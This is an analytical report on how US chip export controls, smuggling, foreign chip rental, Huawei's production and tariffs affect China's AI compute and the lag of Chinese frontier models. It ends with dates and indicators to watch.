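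The construction figures would be the most convincing, because they show companies risking their own money on the policy, but they will be slow to change. A company that became confident in the tariffs in early 2027 would still need time to find a site, get permits and order equipment, so a rise might not appear until 2028.

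## What each reading predicts for frontier AI

US policy affects Chinese AI mainly through compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their models. If Washington holds its limit on chips, China's compute should stay far behind America's or fall further back, and its models should trail by more each year. If Washington loosens and tightens the limit as negotiations change, Chinese companies should stock up whenever they can and switch to Chinese chips in between. How far their models trail would then depend on the latest deal.

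### How policy reaches a Chinese developer

A Chinese AI company can buy American chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in other countries or use Chinese ones. When Washington closes one of these routes, some of the demand moves to the others. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the H20 ban of 2025, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI adds that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall at first when the ban ended. A company that expects the rules to change again has good reason to keep every route open.

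US policy also limits how many chips China can make. Chinese factories struggle to produce good processors in large numbers because they lack the most advanced lithography machines, and they don't have enough high-bandwidth memory to finish all the processors they do produce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

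The United States would therefore lose a lot by trading away the memory controls. Kelly and Hirson warn that if Washington eased them to sell more to China, its partners would have less reason to keep their own restrictions on related equipment.

### What each policy would do to the gap

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies under two scenarios. In one, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies, and the US lead peaks at seven times in 2027. In the other, Washington enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the lead grows from six times to twelve in 2027.

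By 2030 the result depends as much on Chinese factories as on Washington:

| US lead in 2030 | After a deal | With firm enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip production grows slowly | 5 times (8 months) | 17 times (15 months) |
| China's chip production grows quickly | 3 times (6 months) | 5 times (8 months) |

The months are not Rhodium's. They are a rough conversion of each lead into the time that Chinese models would trail if compute were all that mattered:

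lag in months = 12 × log *G* ÷ log *g*

Here *G* is the US lead, and *g* is the factor by which the effective compute behind leading models grows each year. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. The table uses a *g* of 10. If *g* were 5, every lag would be about 43% longer.

Enforcement makes a large difference if Chinese production stays weak and a much smaller one if it grows rapidly. A fivefold lead in 2030 would fit either policy, so the lead in 2027 will be better evidence of which one the US followed.

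Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because shifting influence in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the United States from committing to either. That is close to what the bargaining reading predicts.

A single decision can also matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (October 2025) examines possible sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship. It estimates that the United States would have a 31-fold lead in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than a fourfold lead with B30A sales. The administration did not approve the sales.

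The US did approve H200 sales to China. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that sales at the permitted maximum would raise China's total processing power by more than 250%. IFP calculates that Chinese companies could use such chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

The effect so far has been much smaller. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that shipments have since halted.

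### How much compute China has

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up every source it could identify:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
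| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 100% |

That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same total. This agreement gives the first estimate some support, but its 90% range is still 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

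Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a much lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. More than half of ChinaTalk's total is smuggled or rented chips. A limit on legal sales did little to restrict those, so the past few years are a poor guide to what a well-enforced limit would do.

### Smuggled chips

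Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

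The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling prosecutors and journalists have found. The total is twice the known amount if they have found half of it, but ten times that amount if they have found a tenth.

The documented part also depends heavily on two cases. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to people at Supermicro, an American server maker, and about 111,000 to Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure comes from some 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If so, the documented total falls by about two-fifths, although Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none.

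Trade statistics give a partial check. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures rarely match, but a gap this large is hard to explain as a clerical error.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. The figure is within Epoch AI's range and may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

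*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traces how the chips arrive, using Chinese government records, company data and South-East Asian trade data. One route is through Chinese universities. Even a leading AI company may depend on such chips. Grunewald reports that Bloomberg found financing documents in which Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, appears to rent banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.

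### Rented chips

Renting has been the largest source of compute for Chinese companies, and it was generally legal until November. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. Those chips have about 45 times the computing power allowed without a licence. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, roughly seven times the limit.

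Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and a data centre abroad. This delay is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because the chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly with one another but far less often with engineers in China.

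Before the new rule, forecasters expected this source to grow from 1 million rented H100-equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

The remote-access rule has put that growth in doubt. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

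These reactions fit the forecast for a limit that stays in place, because companies are giving up business they could have kept if they expected a quick reversal. But the reactions are only weeks old. The limit also still has a large gap, because Chinese companies may use data centres in the United States from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. In Rhodium's deal scenario, this access would become official.

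### Huawei and the Horinger data centre

Chinese chips are the only source that Washington cannot cut off directly. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, according to IDC figures that Reuters published and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) summarises. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that analysts expect Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of the home market.

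Such figures are a poor measure of capability because they count a weak chip the same as a strong one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Feith told senators that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

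Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates China's compute gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around its buildings. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the chips can draw. The four buildings with dense cooling could supply 286 megawatts to their computers, though one had not yet shown signs of operating.

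Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip starts work four months after its sale. They estimated that there are about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

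Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Only two of the other Chinese data centres they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Both readings predict growth in Chinese chips, so that growth doesn't help to choose between them, though its speed may differ. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told Tao that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the switch to Chinese chips, since companies that had planned to run their models on H200s now need an alternative.

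### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. On December 3, 2026, the best model with openly published weights was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

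The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap in cybersecurity in October. It compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the best open models are Chinese.

Some observers expect the overall lag to grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, and CNBC reported Tao's view that the gap could widen through 2027. These are forecasts, and the November rule is too recent to have affected any model now on sale.

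With a sixfold US lead in compute, the formula above gives a lag of a little over nine months. A three-month lag would correspond to a lead of only 1.8 times. Something other than compute must therefore be making up much of the difference.

### Why the gap in models is smaller

One reason is that nobody trains a model with a whole country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China gathered more of its chips in one project, its best model could improve without any change in the national total. But DeepSeek is even further behind its American competitors in compute than the national figures imply, so the other reasons must matter a lot.

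**Copying from outputs.** A developer can send a stronger model many questions, record the answers and train its own model on them. This technique, called distillation, lets the developer skip much of the experimentation needed to find out what works. American companies are now trying to stop it, and Ahmed lists their efforts alongside the chip controls as a reason Chinese models may fall behind. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

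Methods improve, so matching last year's best model takes less compute than building it did. Suppose the first company needs 100,000 chips to reach some level of ability. If better methods cut that requirement by four-fifths within a year, a competitor can reach the same level with 20,000. Researchers in both countries also publish many of their methods, so the competitor does not have to discover all of them itself.

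**Unreleased models.** Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. If American companies delay releases for safety reasons, Chinese models will appear to catch up even if the true gap is growing.

A shortage of compute also has effects that benchmarks do not measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run, so a company with few chips may still train one excellent model but struggle to serve its customers. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for free users.

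DeepSeek can relieve some of that pressure with Chinese chips. The company says Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run a finished model for customers. Training a leading model on them is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

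Chinese models can also spread without Chinese compute, because anyone can download an open model and run it elsewhere. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that these models can run on American chips and cloud services. The November rule restricts compute for Chinese companies, so it does not stop an American company from running a Chinese model for its own customers. Even a firmly held limit on chips would do little to reduce the use of models China has already published.

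### What tariffs add to a US data centre

Tariffs could narrow the compute gap by making data centres in the US more expensive. To estimate roughly how much more, suppose a company builds a data centre that would cost $10 billion without tariffs and pays the full tariff on everything it imports. The costs and import shares below are assumptions.

| Item | Cost | Imported | Tariff | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
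| Servers, chips and network equipment | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | 25% | $200 million |
| Steel | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion | 50% | $50 million |
| Land, labour and other items | $1.2 billion | – | – | $0 |

The tariffs add $250 million, or 2.5%. If American makers of steel and equipment raised their own prices by as much as the tariffs, the increase would be $650 million, or 6.5%.

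The exemptions matter more than the tariffs. If servers, chips and network equipment faced the 15% tariff that USTR has proposed for most Taiwanese goods, the company would pay another $975 million. The total increase would be about 12%, even if American suppliers did not raise their prices.

Neither cost increase would change the American lead in compute much. With a fixed budget, a 2.5% increase would reduce a sixfold lead to about 5.9 times, and a 12% increase would reduce it to about 5.3. American companies also have far more to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for one year, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. Export controls therefore affect the gap much more than tariffs do.

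### Talks on AI safety

The limit on chips also affects what the two governments can offer each other on AI safety. Ng reports that before meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to improve communication on AI-related risks. Better communication could help in an accident, but it does not require either country to limit its models. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls.

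Rhodium Group associates one argument for a firm limit with Anthropic. AI companies already use AI to help build new models, and may eventually have systems that build their successors without people. According to this argument, if that is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can safely do so only if China slows down too, and chip controls would slow China without its consent.

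Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this. It has also published two scenarios for 2028 that depend on whether the United States keeps its advantage in compute.

A lead of a few months matters more if such systems arrive suddenly, because the first country to build them might gain a decisive advantage. If AI instead speeds up research gradually, a competitor three months behind has time to respond, and selling it chips is less risky. Jensen Huang, among others, expects gradual progress.

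Even a government with a firm plan could trade some access to chips for a safety agreement, if China accepted restrictions on dangerous AI training and let inspectors verify compliance. But the sales Washington has already allowed make such an agreement harder, because Beijing has less reason to accept inspections if it expects Washington to allow chip sales in return for a share of the revenue.

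### Dates to watch

The following results would help to separate the two readings:

| Date | What to check | If Washington holds the limit | If the limit is open to bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Expected Trump-Xi meeting at the G20 summit in Miami | Chip rules stay, or change in return for AI commitments that inspectors can check | Easier access to chips alongside purchases |
| February 17, 2027 | Licences for foreign data centres with large Chinese customers | Few licences, with published standards | A postponement, or many licences after a deal |
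| End of 2027 | US lead in compute, by Rhodium's measure | About 12 times | About 7 times |
| End of 2027 | Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad | Well below 1 million H100-equivalents | Close to the forecast of 2.8 million |
| End of 2027 | Lag of the best Chinese model | Nine months or more | Shorter after each opening, longer after each ban |
| 2028 | Huawei's output of compute | About 1% of Nvidia's | A larger share, after Washington eases memory controls |

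The lag in models is the least reliable of these signs, because it also depends on distillation and on which models American companies release. The February deadline is more useful because it is less than three months away and data-centre owners will have to decide by then whether to apply for a licence, drop their Chinese customers or bet that Washington will change the rule.
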